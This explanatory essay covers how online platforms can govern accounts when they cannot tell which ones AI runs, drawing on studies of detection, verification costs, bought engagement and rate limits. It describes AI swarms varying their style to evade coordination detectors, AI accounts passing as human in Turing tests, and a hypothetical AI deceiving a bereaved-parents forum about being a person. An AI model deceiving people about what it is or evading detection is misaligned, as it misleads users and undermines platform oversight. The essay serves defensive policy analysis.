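# Governing online platforms without knowing which accounts are run by AI

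## Why platforms need rules that do not depend on spotting AI

An online platform is a website or app where people publish, comment, vote, trade or message one another, such as a social network, forum, review site or marketplace. To take part, a visitor usually opens an account, which consists of a name, a login and a record of everything done under that name. The people who run the platform can see all of this, but not who or what is typing. An account's operator is the person, organisation or AI system that controls it, and one operator may control thousands of accounts.

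Most platforms count accounts as though each were a separate person, so a post with 500 upvotes looks like a post that 500 people liked. One operator can exploit this by running many accounts to gain the influence of many independent participants. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The practice is older than modern AI, and the gap between accounts and people is considerable. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, estimates that duplicates make up roughly a tenth of its monthly active users and false accounts around 4%, according to Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal for websites that admit only visitors for whom a person vouches.

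Someone who runs fifty fake accounts by hand has to write for all fifty, and the accounts eventually start to sound alike. A language model can do the writing, give each account a distinct style and answer replies at any hour. A rule that applies only to AI accounts requires someone to work out which accounts those are. A neutral rule avoids this problem because it applies to every account in the same way. For example, a platform can bar all accounts from messaging more than fifty strangers a day and enforce the limit by counting messages.

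### Four strategies

A platform worried about AI-run accounts can use four strategies. It can set neutral rules, detect AI, require AI to disclose itself, or verify that people stand behind accounts. These strategies differ mainly in what the platform has to know.

Detection works only if the platform correctly infers from an account's writing, timing, device or connections that a machine runs it, and then removes, labels or demotes the account.

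Disclosure rules make the people who make or use AI responsible for identifying it. European Union law partly relies on this approach. According to *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024), the AI Act and the Digital Services Act require certain providers and deployers of AI systems to detect and disclose manipulated content, and very large platforms and search engines to identify and reduce the systemic risks of synthetic content. Meta labels images, video and audio when it finds a standard marker of AI generation in the file or when the user declares that the content is AI-generated. Fisher and colleagues support such labels because readers have an interest in knowing where a claim comes from, but they point out that users who mean to deceive will leave the label off and choose software that adds no watermark. A disclosure law therefore informs the public about honest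 operators and gives platforms grounds to punish dishonest ones, but platforms must still detect the dishonest ones first.

A platform that verifies users asks for evidence that a person is behind the account, so it does not need to recognise AI. The Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation for people who work on platform safety, lists methods including text-message codes, codes sent by post and government identity documents. It judges these methods harder to abuse at scale than puzzles, but expensive and highly intrusive. Verification also does not establish whether a person or a program uses the account after the check. Porcelli's design lets a person delegate browsing to a program, and a verified person may publish a page that a machine wrote.

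Of the four strategies, neutral rules require the least knowledge, because the platform only needs to observe what accounts do. The strategies can and often should be combined. For example, a daily message limit per account is much more effective when each person can hold only one account.

### How well detection works

The best-known evidence comes from versions of the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a person from a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge chatted with one partner for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans.

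The edge disappeared in a harder version of the test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the same two researchers had each judge talk to a person and an AI system at once, on a split screen, and then say which was the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Judges guessing at random would pick the machine as the human 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona (69% among the students, 76% among the online workers), and in 36% when it had only a minimal instruction. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, which suggests that they were paying attention.

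A score of 73% is stranger than a score of 50%, which judges would have produced if they could perceive no difference between the machine and the person. These judges did perceive a difference but misread it, choosing the machine because it matched their idea of a person better than the actual person did. The gap between 73% and 36% also matters, because an operator who wants to hide will take the trouble to write the longer instruction that produced the higher score.

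Reading what an account has written is no more reliable a way to spot AI than conversing with it. Porcelli cites a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman in which 4,600 participants read self-introductions and could not detect which ones a language model had written. Someone looking at a stranger's profile is in a similar situation.

In some experiments, however, people could still identify AI output at above-chance rates. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes 647 raters who tried to pick out the AI's choices in a set of economic games. They mostly did no better than chance when they saw only the choices, but they beat chance in every game but one when they also saw the written reasons for each choice. In *A moral Turing test*, participants could spot moral judgements by the older model GPT-3.5 at above-chance rates,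 even after the researchers had reworked the text to sound more human. But a platform that has to decide whom to ban needs more than above-chance accuracy, and all the models in these experiments are now old.

Platforms have long relied on automated checks as well as human judgement. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, such as picking out the squares that contain a bicycle, which a site sets on the assumption that people can solve it and programs cannot. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial solving services and found that they beat puzzle challenges 100% of the time, but succeeded on average only 23% of the time against a background score, which rates the risk of each visit without setting a puzzle. Puzzles now mostly inconvenience people, and Porcelli notes that people have been finding them harder. The background score still stops a good deal of cheap automation.

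Another kind of detector looks for coordinated groups instead of judging single accounts. If three hundred accounts post the same sentence within a minute, they are probably not independent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) explains why this method is also becoming less reliable. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Detectors of coordination look for activity too similar to have arisen by chance, and a swarm can vary its slang, faces and posting rhythms. These detectors can also flag genuine movements, since a real protest produces thousands of similar posts in an afternoon. Schroeder and colleagues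 still want detectors running all the time, but they describe the contest as an arms race and do not expect detectors to stop every attack. They aim to make attacks harder to carry out and more likely to be discovered.

Even a good detector can flag many people and miss many AI accounts. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 50,000 of them run by AI, and a detector catches 90% of the AI accounts while wrongly flagging only 2% of the accounts run by people. It will flag 45,000 AI accounts and 19,000 people, so roughly three in ten flagged accounts are run by people. It will also miss 5,000 AI accounts. If AI accounts are rarer, people make up a larger share of those flagged.

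### What happened to Digg

Digg, a news site started in 2004, ranked stories by users' votes and drew around 40 million visitors a month in its best years. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of the rival site Reddit, and they opened a public test version on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot. On 13 March, the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced that it was closing.

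Digg had expected bots and planned to combine several signals of trust. It had also considered asking people to prove that they owned a product before they could post in some communities. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes Mezzell's closing letter, which says that spammers trying to raise pages in Google's rankings immediately noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. AI agents and automated accounts arrived within hours. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts, using its own tools and those of outside suppliers. "None of it was enough," Mezzell wrote. He argued that Digg had no basis for a community site once it could not trust that votes and comments were real.

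This explanation calls for some caution because it comes from the company that failed. Singh (2026), in *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, reported for Reuters that Digg had also failed to find a market against larger, established platforms. The number of bans also doesn't show how many of the accounts AI systems ran and how many ran on old-fashioned scripts. That distinction hardly mattered for Digg, since either kind could corrupt the votes. The spammers came because links from brand-new accounts had search value. A rule denying that value to every new account's links would have targeted their motive directly, without anyone deciding which accounts were AI.

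Digg came back in May 2026 in a different form. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* describes a site that follows 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media, drawn from their connections on the social network X. Using a fixed list prevents fake accounts from influencing the site, however many there are, but it also excludes interested readers who are not on the list.

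### Douceur's result

Digg's problem has a theoretical counterpart. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system with no central authority cannot in general stop one party from appearing to be many. In Porcelli's summary of the result, the solution is a trusted agency that certifies identities.

A computer that deals with strangers over a network receives only messages from them. It can set them a test, such as a payment or a hard calculation, but a party with enough resources can pass more than once. If each admission requires an amount *c* of some resource and an operator has an amount *B*, the operator can appear as roughly *B*/*c* participants. Raising *c* reduces that number, but because people have unequal resources, it also excludes honest people who have less than *c*.

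Douceur's result applies even to a platform such as Digg, which has a central owner and central servers, because the authority it requires is one that can certify that two accounts belong to two different parties. A platform that opens an account for anyone with an email address cannot do this unless it checks identities or relies on a body that does. Porcelli recalls two old objections to such checks from the designers of a defence called SybilGuard: it is hard to establish one authority that every user in the world trusts, and demands for sensitive information scare users away.

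A platform that declines to check identities must therefore accept some Sybil accounts. It can still control how much money or effort each extra account takes and how much that account achieves.

### The argument for neutral rules, and its weak points

The case for neutral rules rests on three claims, each open to a serious objection. The first is that platforms cannot reliably tell human accounts from AI accounts. The second is that the harm comes from volume, coordination and rule-breaking, whoever the author is. The third is that rules can limit those things directly.

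Platforms have good reason to keep using detection, but they should not rest the whole system on it. A defender of detection can say that the Turing tests measure the wrong thing, because a judge in an experiment has five minutes of text, while a platform has months of log-ins, device records and connections between accounts. The 23% success rate against background scoring shows that signals of this kind still keep out a lot of crude automation. But the operators who get through are the careful and well-paid ones, whom a platform most needs to stop. Mistaking real users for bots also does harm, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that people can use false accusations of being a bot to discredit them.

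Fisher and colleagues give the fullest defence of the claim that a post's harm comes from its content, whether or not AI made it. One of their examples is a post claiming that, according to geologists, everyone should eat a small rock each day. Readers are equally likely to believe the post and be harmed by it whether a person invented it or copied it from a chatbot, so Fisher and colleagues conclude that a platform has no good reason to treat the two cases differently. They add that special rules for AI content tend to be too narrow. An earlier Meta policy, for example, covered AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had never said, but not faked actions, still images or sound recordings. To close every such gap, a platform would have to duplicate its whole rulebook for AI content.

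Fisher and colleagues make their argument about content, and they assume at first that readers do not know a machine was involved. Applying it to accounts is a further step, and the hardest case is an account that does harm only by posing as human. Suppose an AI system runs an account on a forum for bereaved parents and posts a few times a week. The account is kind, sells nothing, stays far below any posting limit and does not coordinate with other accounts. For a year the other members believe that the person behind it has lost a child. The lie about being human wrongs them, and most would feel wronged if they found out. Fisher and colleagues grant that people have an interest in genuine contact with other people, and they hold that neutral content rules are compatible with an aggressive effort to remove undeclared bots. A platform can even word the ban neutrally, for example "no account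 may lie about who is behind it", since a human impostor on the same forum does a similar wrong. But someone still has to discover the lie before the platform can enforce the ban. Neutral rules on volume would not protect the bereaved parents, so a forum mainly concerned with this sort of harm has a reason to verify its members.

Volume may also cause less harm than the argument implies. Schroeder and colleagues recall the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Their own claims about what swarms might do to democracies are conditional. They most fear false independence, because people adjust their views to what others around them seem to think, and a thousand voices that look separate carry more weight than one voice repeated a thousand times. This is the harm of a Sybil attack, and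 it would be the same if a thousand hired people wrote the posts.

The remaining claim, that rules can limit these harms directly, is only partly true, because rules act on accounts while the harm comes from operators. Fifty messages a day is a tight limit for one account, but an operator with 5,000 accounts can send 250,000 messages a day without breaking it. If the accounts differ enough in style, no single one looks suspicious. Tightening the limit to five messages still allows the operator 25,000 a day, and it makes the platform nearly useless for an honest newcomer who wants to find a flat or organise a street party. Neutral rules can limit the influence an operator gains from each account, but how much protection that gives depends on how hard it is to open another.

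### Three tests for any design

Since no rule stops every operator, designs have to be compared by what they achieve and what they cost everyone else.

Privacy depends on what users must reveal, to whom, and whether anyone can then connect their activity in different places. A limit on posts per hour requires users to reveal nothing new, while a passport scan reveals a great deal and remains a risk for as long as somebody stores it. Schroeder and colleagues point out that real-name policies can endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who rely on anonymity to speak safely.

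A rule can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Millions of people online have no identity document, so a rule that requires one shuts them out. A fee of a few dollars, though trivial in some countries, could buy a day's food in others. Rules that favour old accounts put new users at a disadvantage.

The third test is whether a design resists a well-funded operator, who can pay for thousands of accounts and AI-written content and can wait for months. Many designs stop amateurs, so doing so is little evidence that a design would pass this test. A well-funded operator will nearly always get some accounts in, as Douceur's result implies. The useful measure is how much influence the operator's money then buys, compared with what an ordinary member has for free.

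## What one more account costs an operator

If a working account costs *p* dollars and a given result takes *n* accounts, the operator pays roughly *p* × *n*. A platform can raise either number. Asking for a phone number raises *p*. Counting a new account's vote at a tenth of the normal weight raises *n* tenfold, which costs honest newcomers no money but reduces their influence too.

Voting is the simplest case. If *N* honest members vote and an operator wants a share *τ* of all the votes, the operator needs *τN*/(1 − *τ*) accounts. Against 300 honest voters, an operator needs 100 accounts for a quarter of the votes and 300 for half. Passing a phone check in the United States costs an average of 26 cents per account, so half the votes would cost $78.

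### The price of passing a phone check

Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone and open the account only when that person types it in. This check slows an operator down only if phone numbers are scarce, and an industry of vendors makes them plentiful. These vendors keep thousands of SIM cards, the chips that give a phone its number, and sell the codes that arrive on them.

Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge track this trade with the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which they introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). They identified seventeen vendors and kept the ten with the most web traffic. They build the index from the daily prices of four vendors at a time and hold the others in reserve. The index covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

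The price of verifying an account varies by country. In the year to July 2025 it averaged $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

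Buying a verification does not always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from the kind of phone number used. Virtual numbers, which companies rent in bulk for business use, often carry data that identifies their source, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. If the buyer also pays for failed attempts, a price of 26 cents per verification becomes 29 cents per working account with the better vendor and $1.24 with the worse one.

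The researchers also looked at prices on eight major platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local has to buy local numbers. The rise suggests extra demand from influence campaigns, but the buyers can't be identified from prices alone.

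A national SIM rule has limited effect for the same reason. Japan's rules make Japanese numbers expensive, which protects people on a messaging app where a foreign number would look odd. On a platform that hides the country of registration, an operator can instead use a British number for about ten cents. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, the first in Europe. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications, but vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Requiring photo identification at the phone shop also reduces privacy and excludes people without the right documents, as any document check does.

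A new account also has no audience. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that change owners, counted 25,404 social media accounts for sale on the marketplace Fameswap. Their asking prices totaled $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each, though a few absurdly high listings inflate that average. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed price totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Even the lower figure is thousands of times the price of a verification, which suggests that much of an account's value lies in its followers and history.

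### Buying the engagement directly

Instead of running its own accounts, an operator can buy likes, comments and followers from sellers who already run large numbers of them. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has tested this market since 2019 by buying fake engagement for its own posts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the newest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and ordered engagement from ten sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 different accounts.

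They put the cost at €252. They give the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so the figure is somewhat uncertain, but even twice that sum would be tiny. At €252, each like, view, comment or share cost about a quarter of a cent, and each account that took part cost less than one cent. That is far less than the price of verifying an account, most likely because the seller uses the same accounts for one customer after another. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk also paid about a quarter of a cent per item in the 2024 round (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2024). Comments, which cost several times as much as likes or views, made up 5% of that order and 18% of the later one, so the same money seems to have bought more in 2025.

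Five weeks after the purchase, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Removal rates ranged from 96% on the Russian network VKontakte to 4% on TikTok, with X at 82% and Instagram at 22%.

Removing a fake account does not always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, yet 70% of the fake engagement was still there after four weeks. On X 43% remained, so an operator who wanted 1,000 likes to last a month would have had to order about 2,300. On Bluesky all of it remained. Sellers delivered about three quarters of the orders within 72 hours, so if a platform promotes posts based on their early popularity, deleting the likes a month later is too late to prevent the promotion.

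### When one phone number serves many accounts

If a phone number costs $3, a thousand accounts must cost at least $3,000 only when each account needs its own number. Platforms often overlook this condition. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when accounts can share a number. They use the term identity amortization for any case where sharing a resource makes a set of accounts cheaper than it would be if each account had its own.

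Let a resource such as a phone number cost *K* and serve up to *m* accounts. Let each account also need something it cannot share, such as its own email address, at a cost of *c*. With one number per account, *g* accounts cost *g*(*K* + *c*). With sharing, the operator needs only *g*/*m* numbers, rounded up to a whole number, and the total is

*K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*.

If *K* = $3, *m* = 10, *c* = $0.05 and *g* = 1,000, the accounts cost 1,000 × $3.05 = $3,050 without sharing. With sharing, the operator buys 100 numbers for $300 and spends $50 on the rest, for a total of $350. A platform that priced the attack at $3,050 would overestimate its cost by a factor of 8.7. This factor cannot exceed *m*, and it approaches *m* as *c* approaches zero.

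The example also shows who pays when a platform makes an account dearer:

- If the price of a phone number rises by $1, an honest user with one account pays $1 more, and the operator pays 10 cents more per account.
- If the cost that accounts cannot share rises by $1, both pay $1 more per account.
- If the platform allows only one account per number, the operator's bill goes back up to $3,050, and the honest user pays what they paid before.

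Maleki and colleagues tested the method on real prices, using 2013 and 2014 figures for Google accounts from an earlier study. A verification code for one account then cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents, and they assume it served five accounts. An estimate based on one code per account would have overstated the operator's cost by a factor of 4.3 with the cheapest SIM cards and 1.6 with the most expensive. When they replaced the old code price with the Cambridge averages for the United States and the United Kingdom, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 4.3, but the SIM prices and the five accounts per card still came from the earlier study.

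Sharing a number among accounts saves money only when a full SIM card costs less per account than the cheapest single code. At 42 cents a card and 14 cents a code, three accounts cost the same either way and the saving starts with the fourth. A limit of three accounts per number would therefore remove the saving. At the newer prices, the limit would have to be one account per number in the United States and between one and four in Britain. A limit of one is hard on families that share a phone and on people who keep separate accounts for work and home. The platform also has to record which accounts belong to which number, which creates a privacy risk.

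A limit on one platform doesn't stop the same SIM card from being used on others. Dek says that a single card can serve hundreds of platforms, and that vendors earn back its price on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram before profiting from the rest. A small forum that allows one account per number may therefore be getting numbers whose price has already been covered by sales for other platforms. Maleki and colleagues' model covers one system at a time, so it leaves out this sharing.

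A network can also have good reasons to loosen a limit of this kind. Tor, which hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, raised its limit from two servers per internet address to eight during 2023 because addresses were scarce. An attacker who wanted to run a quarter of the servers in one important role would have needed 938 servers, which required 469 addresses under the old limit and 118 under the new one. The change reduced the modelled cost of the attack by 8% to 72%, depending on how much an address costs relative to a server. Nobody has shown that an attacker took advantage of the change.

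### Costs paid once and costs paid every week

These sums describe the cost of getting accounts at one moment, but a patient operator also cares how the cost grows over time. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the same research group, divides time into periods and defines *C*(*s*, *T*) as the least an operator must spend to hold the influence of *s* ordinary participants for *T* periods. It then compares two kinds of resource.

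Money held as a deposit and computing hardware belong to the kind that an operator buys once and reuses. The proof for this kind assumes that:

- the operator can divide the resource among any number of accounts;
- total influence depends only on the total amount of the resource, however the operator divides it;
- the resource keeps its value from one period to the next;
- the operator can move it from one account to another.

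If one participant's influence takes an amount *r*, then for *s* participants the operator buys *sr* at the start and afterwards pays only to coordinate the accounts. The researchers assume that this coordination cost grows more slowly than *s* × *T*, where *T* is the number of periods. If so, the cost per participant per period falls towards zero as the campaign gets larger and longer.

Each participant must supply the other kind of resource anew in each period. A participant can supply only a limited amount, which can't be credited to another participant or carried over to a later period. Examples are a person taking part in real time and a device that must do its own work. The operator therefore needs at least *r* for each of *s* participants in each of *T* periods, or at least *rsT* in total.

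Suppose that *r* is $3 and an operator wants the influence of 1,000 people for a year of 52 weeks. A reusable resource costs $3,000 plus coordination, and waiting a few months before acting adds very little. If the resource must be replaced every week, the total is $156,000. A rule that makes newcomers wait or leave a refundable deposit is a much smaller obstacle to someone who can tie up money for a year than to someone who wants to post today.

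The second half of the theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, since a cost that every participant must pay in every period grows with the number of participants and the number of periods. The theorem is most useful for classifying designs, and some of the classifications are surprising. A posting limit makes the operator's cost grow in this way only if the platform attaches it to something the operator cannot copy or transfer, and an ordinary account does not meet that condition. The first half of the theorem does not cover mechanisms that give large holdings less than proportional influence.

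Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that real systems only approximate the second kind of resource. People can rent out devices or be paid to take part on someone else's behalf, and automation can increase how much one participant supplies. A cost that grows steadily with the number of accounts can also stay small. If running an account takes a tenth of a cent of computing a day, 1,000 accounts cost $365 a year.

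Most phone-verified accounts are reusable, so an operator can buy one, keep it and later sell it, unless the platform removes it. If a platform deletes half of an operator's accounts every five weeks, roughly the average rate in the newest NATO StratCom test, keeping 1,000 accounts alive for a year takes about 5,000 replacements. At 35 cents each, the price in the earlier example, the replacements cost $1,750, five times the original purchase. At TikTok's removal rate of 4%, they would cost about $140. Detection can therefore be worth having even when it misses many accounts, because the operator has to keep buying replacements. Accounts that post little and don't sell likes in bulk would probably last longer than those in the test.

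### Whether more accounts bring more influence

Each account adds the same amount of influence to a vote, but not to persuasion. The best-documented test of persuasion is the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers from 1,496 American users, collected before and during the election campaign, to the posts that appeared in their feeds.

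1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in those feeds, so an operator with 99% fewer accounts could have had nearly the same reach. Most people who saw the posts saw them through retweets by ordinary users, without following the accounts that wrote them. In the last month the average respondent's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who mostly needed no persuading to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

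The finding of no detectable effect mentioned earlier comes from this study. Eady and colleagues estimated a shift in the vote of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards. This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a very small one. The study is observational, covers only Twitter, and can't measure how public alarm about the campaign affected trust in elections.

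Simulation results are less reassuring. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) modelled a social network of people and fake accounts. Truong and colleagues published a later version of the study in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. In the 2019 version, each simulated user has a short feed and at each turn either posts something new or reshares an item from the feed, favouring the items that look best. People's posts are as good as they look, while fake accounts post worthless items that look at least as attractive as people's posts.

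The average quality of circulating content fell abruptly once the average person followed about 1% or more of the fake accounts, or ten out of 1,000. Targeting users with many followers added little harm below that level. Above it, targeting them did less harm than choosing the fake accounts' followers at random, because the junk was concentrated in a few feeds that were already full of it.

These results are compatible because Lou and colleagues measure what circulates, while Eady and colleagues measure what people believed and how they voted. A campaign can fill feeds with low-quality posts without changing a vote. The model also assumes that people already follow the fake accounts, and getting followed is the hard part. Operators can get around this by commenting under posts that already have readers. In an analysis for the NATO StratCom report, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts,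 describes newer AI-assisted accounts doing this under posts by journalists and influencers. This is evidence of a change in tactics, but whether it persuades anyone is still unknown.

Extra accounts help an operator more when the platform's software gives each account influence automatically than when other people have to grant it. If votes decide a ranking, an operator with 300 accounts has 300 votes as soon as the accounts exist. But if an account needs followers before anyone sees it, most of those accounts may give the operator no influence.

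### Two budgets

The figures below are illustrative. Each operator buys verifications from a vendor at the US average of 26 cents each, and nine in ten work. Each account publishes one AI-written post a day, at an assumed cost of a tenth of a cent. The small operator works alone and wants 100 accounts for five weeks. The well-funded operator wants 10,000 accounts for a year, loses half of them every five weeks, and pays three staff an assumed $60,000 each.

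| | Small operator | Well-funded operator |
|---|---|---|
| First set of accounts | $29 | $2,900 |
| Replacements | none | $14,400 |
| AI-written posts | $3.50 | $3,650 |
| Staff | own time | $180,000 |
| **Total** | **about $32** | **about $201,000** |

Accounts make up nearly all of the small operator's costs but less than a tenth of the large, well-funded operator's, so doubling the price of a verification would almost double the small operator's costs and raise the large operator's by about 9%. The accounts' country can affect the cost more than the size of the operation does. If the 10,000 accounts had to be Japanese, verification alone would cost about $329,000 over the year.

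A platform would have to add about $3.35 to the cost of each account to double the total budget of the well-funded operator, which goes through 60,000 accounts a year. An honest user would pay the $3.35 once. But if the platform charged per phone number instead, and ten accounts could share a number, the charge would have to be $33.50, and an honest user with one account would pay all of it.

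## Rate limits

Besides making accounts more expensive, a platform can limit what each one does. A rate limit is a cap on how many actions an account, credential or item can take or receive in a given time, such as 50 posts a day from each account. Against a determined operator, the size of the cap matters less than whether it applies per account, per credential or per item, because that determines what the operator needs more of to get around it.

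| What the count attaches to | Example | How an operator gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 50 posts a day from each account | More accounts |
| Credential | 100 requests an hour for each paid subscription | More subscriptions |
| Network address | 1,000 page views an hour from each address | More addresses |
| Recipient | 20 messages a day from strangers to each user | More accounts don't help, but a few can use up the allowance |
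| Item | A widely forwarded message goes to one chat at a time | Fresh copies of the item |

The limit per recipient lets an attacker block genuine messages. Suppose a journalist accepts 20 messages a day from strangers and each account may send five. Four accounts, which cost 40 cents in total at ten cents each, can fill the quota every morning and shut out any genuine source who writes later.

### The token bucket

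Many services enforce limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. The tokens are only a number that the platform stores for each account:

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens.
2. Each action removes one token.
3. If the bucket is empty, the platform refuses the action or delays it.
4. The bucket refills at *r* tokens an hour until it holds *b* again.

If an account can hold up to *b* tokens, regains *r* an hour and spends one on each action, it can take at most *b* + *rT* actions in any period of *T* hours. With ten tokens and a refill of two an hour, someone who has been away all day can send ten messages at once and then one every half hour. A daily count that resets at midnight is easier to explain, but a limit of 50 allows 100 messages within a few minutes, half just before the reset and half just after.

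A large bucket that refills slowly suits human habits better than a small one that refills quickly. If the bucket holds ten tokens and refills at two an hour, a person who comes online for an hour each evening can send 12 messages, while a program that runs all day can send 48. If it holds 40 tokens and refills at ten a day, both can average at most ten messages a day, and the person can still save up tokens for one busy evening.

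### How many accounts a limit demands

An operator who wants to publish *V* posts a day needs *V*/*L* accounts if each account is limited to *L* posts a day. For 100,000 posts a day, that means 2,000 accounts under a limit of 50 and 20,000 under a limit of 5. Vendors charge roughly $0.10 to verify an account on X, and at that price the accounts cost $200 and $2,000. Tightening the limit from 50 to 5 therefore costs the operator another $1,800, and it lowers the maximum for every honest user by 45 posts a day.

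If all 20,000 accounts survive for 30 days, they publish three million posts, and the accounts cost less than a tenth of a cent per post. Writing the posts with AI, at the tenth of a cent per post assumed earlier, would cost $3,000, which is more than the accounts cost.

Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, wants sites to tie rate limits to something scarce, and suggests paid subscriptions, phone numbers, email addresses and accounts in good standing. Phone numbers are a weak choice in most countries because vendors sell them cheaply, and email addresses are weaker still because they are even cheaper. Limits on ordinary accounts still reduce the damage a careless spammer or a hijacked account can do before somebody notices, but a well-funded operator can get around them by buying more accounts at little expense.

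### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, limits messages as well as senders. Until July 2018, a user could forward a message to up to 256 people. The company began to restrict forwarding after mob lynchings in India linked to messages in WhatsApp groups, according to MIT Technology Review. After a six-month test, it extended a limit of five chats at once to all users in January 2019 (WhatsApp, 2018). Since April 2020, a message that has already been forwarded many times can go to only one chat at a time.

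WhatsApp credits the earlier limits with a 25% fall in forwarding worldwide. Two weeks after introducing the one-chat rule, the company reported a 70% fall in the number of "highly forwarded" messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures come from the company and measure forwarding, which the rules directly restrict. They don't measure how many people saw a rumour or believed it.

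Unlike a limit on senders, the one-chat rule uses a count attached to the message. According to WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's development, each message contains a hidden counter that goes up with every forward. The counter does not record who wrote or forwarded the message, so it works on an encrypted service without identifying anyone. An operator with 1,000 accounts gains nothing by passing a message among them, since the counter keeps rising.

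The rule also has little effect on ordinary use. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) found that only about 1% of the messages that people in India and Brazil donated to researchers carried the "frequently forwarded" label, which WhatsApp applies after a chain of at least five forwards.

However, the counter tracks each chain of forwards separately, and the same picture can start a new chain. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups for political discussion in Brazil. It found that the limits were easy to circumvent, and that 59% of the duplicates of content WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times carried no flag. Some of the 70% fall may therefore reflect people sharing the same material in unflagged copies. Language models weaken such limits further because they can produce a thousand versions of one rumour, each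 of which counts as a new item.

Even if every forward counted, a limit of five chats would slow a popular message without stopping it. If everyone who receives a message forwards it to 256 new chats, it reaches 65,536 chats in two rounds. If they each forward it to only five, it takes seven rounds to reach a similar number, 78,125.

An earlier study, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019), tested this on a more realistic network. The researchers collected images from thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around national elections, and linked any two groups that shared a member. They then simulated a message spreading from one user. Each person who saw it had a fixed chance of sharing it with at most 5, 20 or 256 groups.

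Lower limits slowed the spread about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold compared with the old limit of 256, but highly viral messages still reached the whole network. A delay can help, because fact-checkers need time to respond and 80% of the real images disappeared within two days. But when the model used the rapid timing observed in India, 60% of users saw the message within 200 minutes, even with a limit of five. The study covers only public groups and came out before the one-chat rule, so it is weak evidence of how a rumour moves among families and friends today.

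### Bulk email

Email providers impose extra duties on high-volume senders. Since February 2024, Gmail has applied stricter rules to bulk senders, described by SiliconANGLE (2023) as those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. They must authenticate their mail, which means proving that it comes from the domain in the sender's address. They must also offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3%, according to Suped, a company that sells email-security tools. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Gmail can temporarily slow the delivery of bulk mail that fails authentication, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

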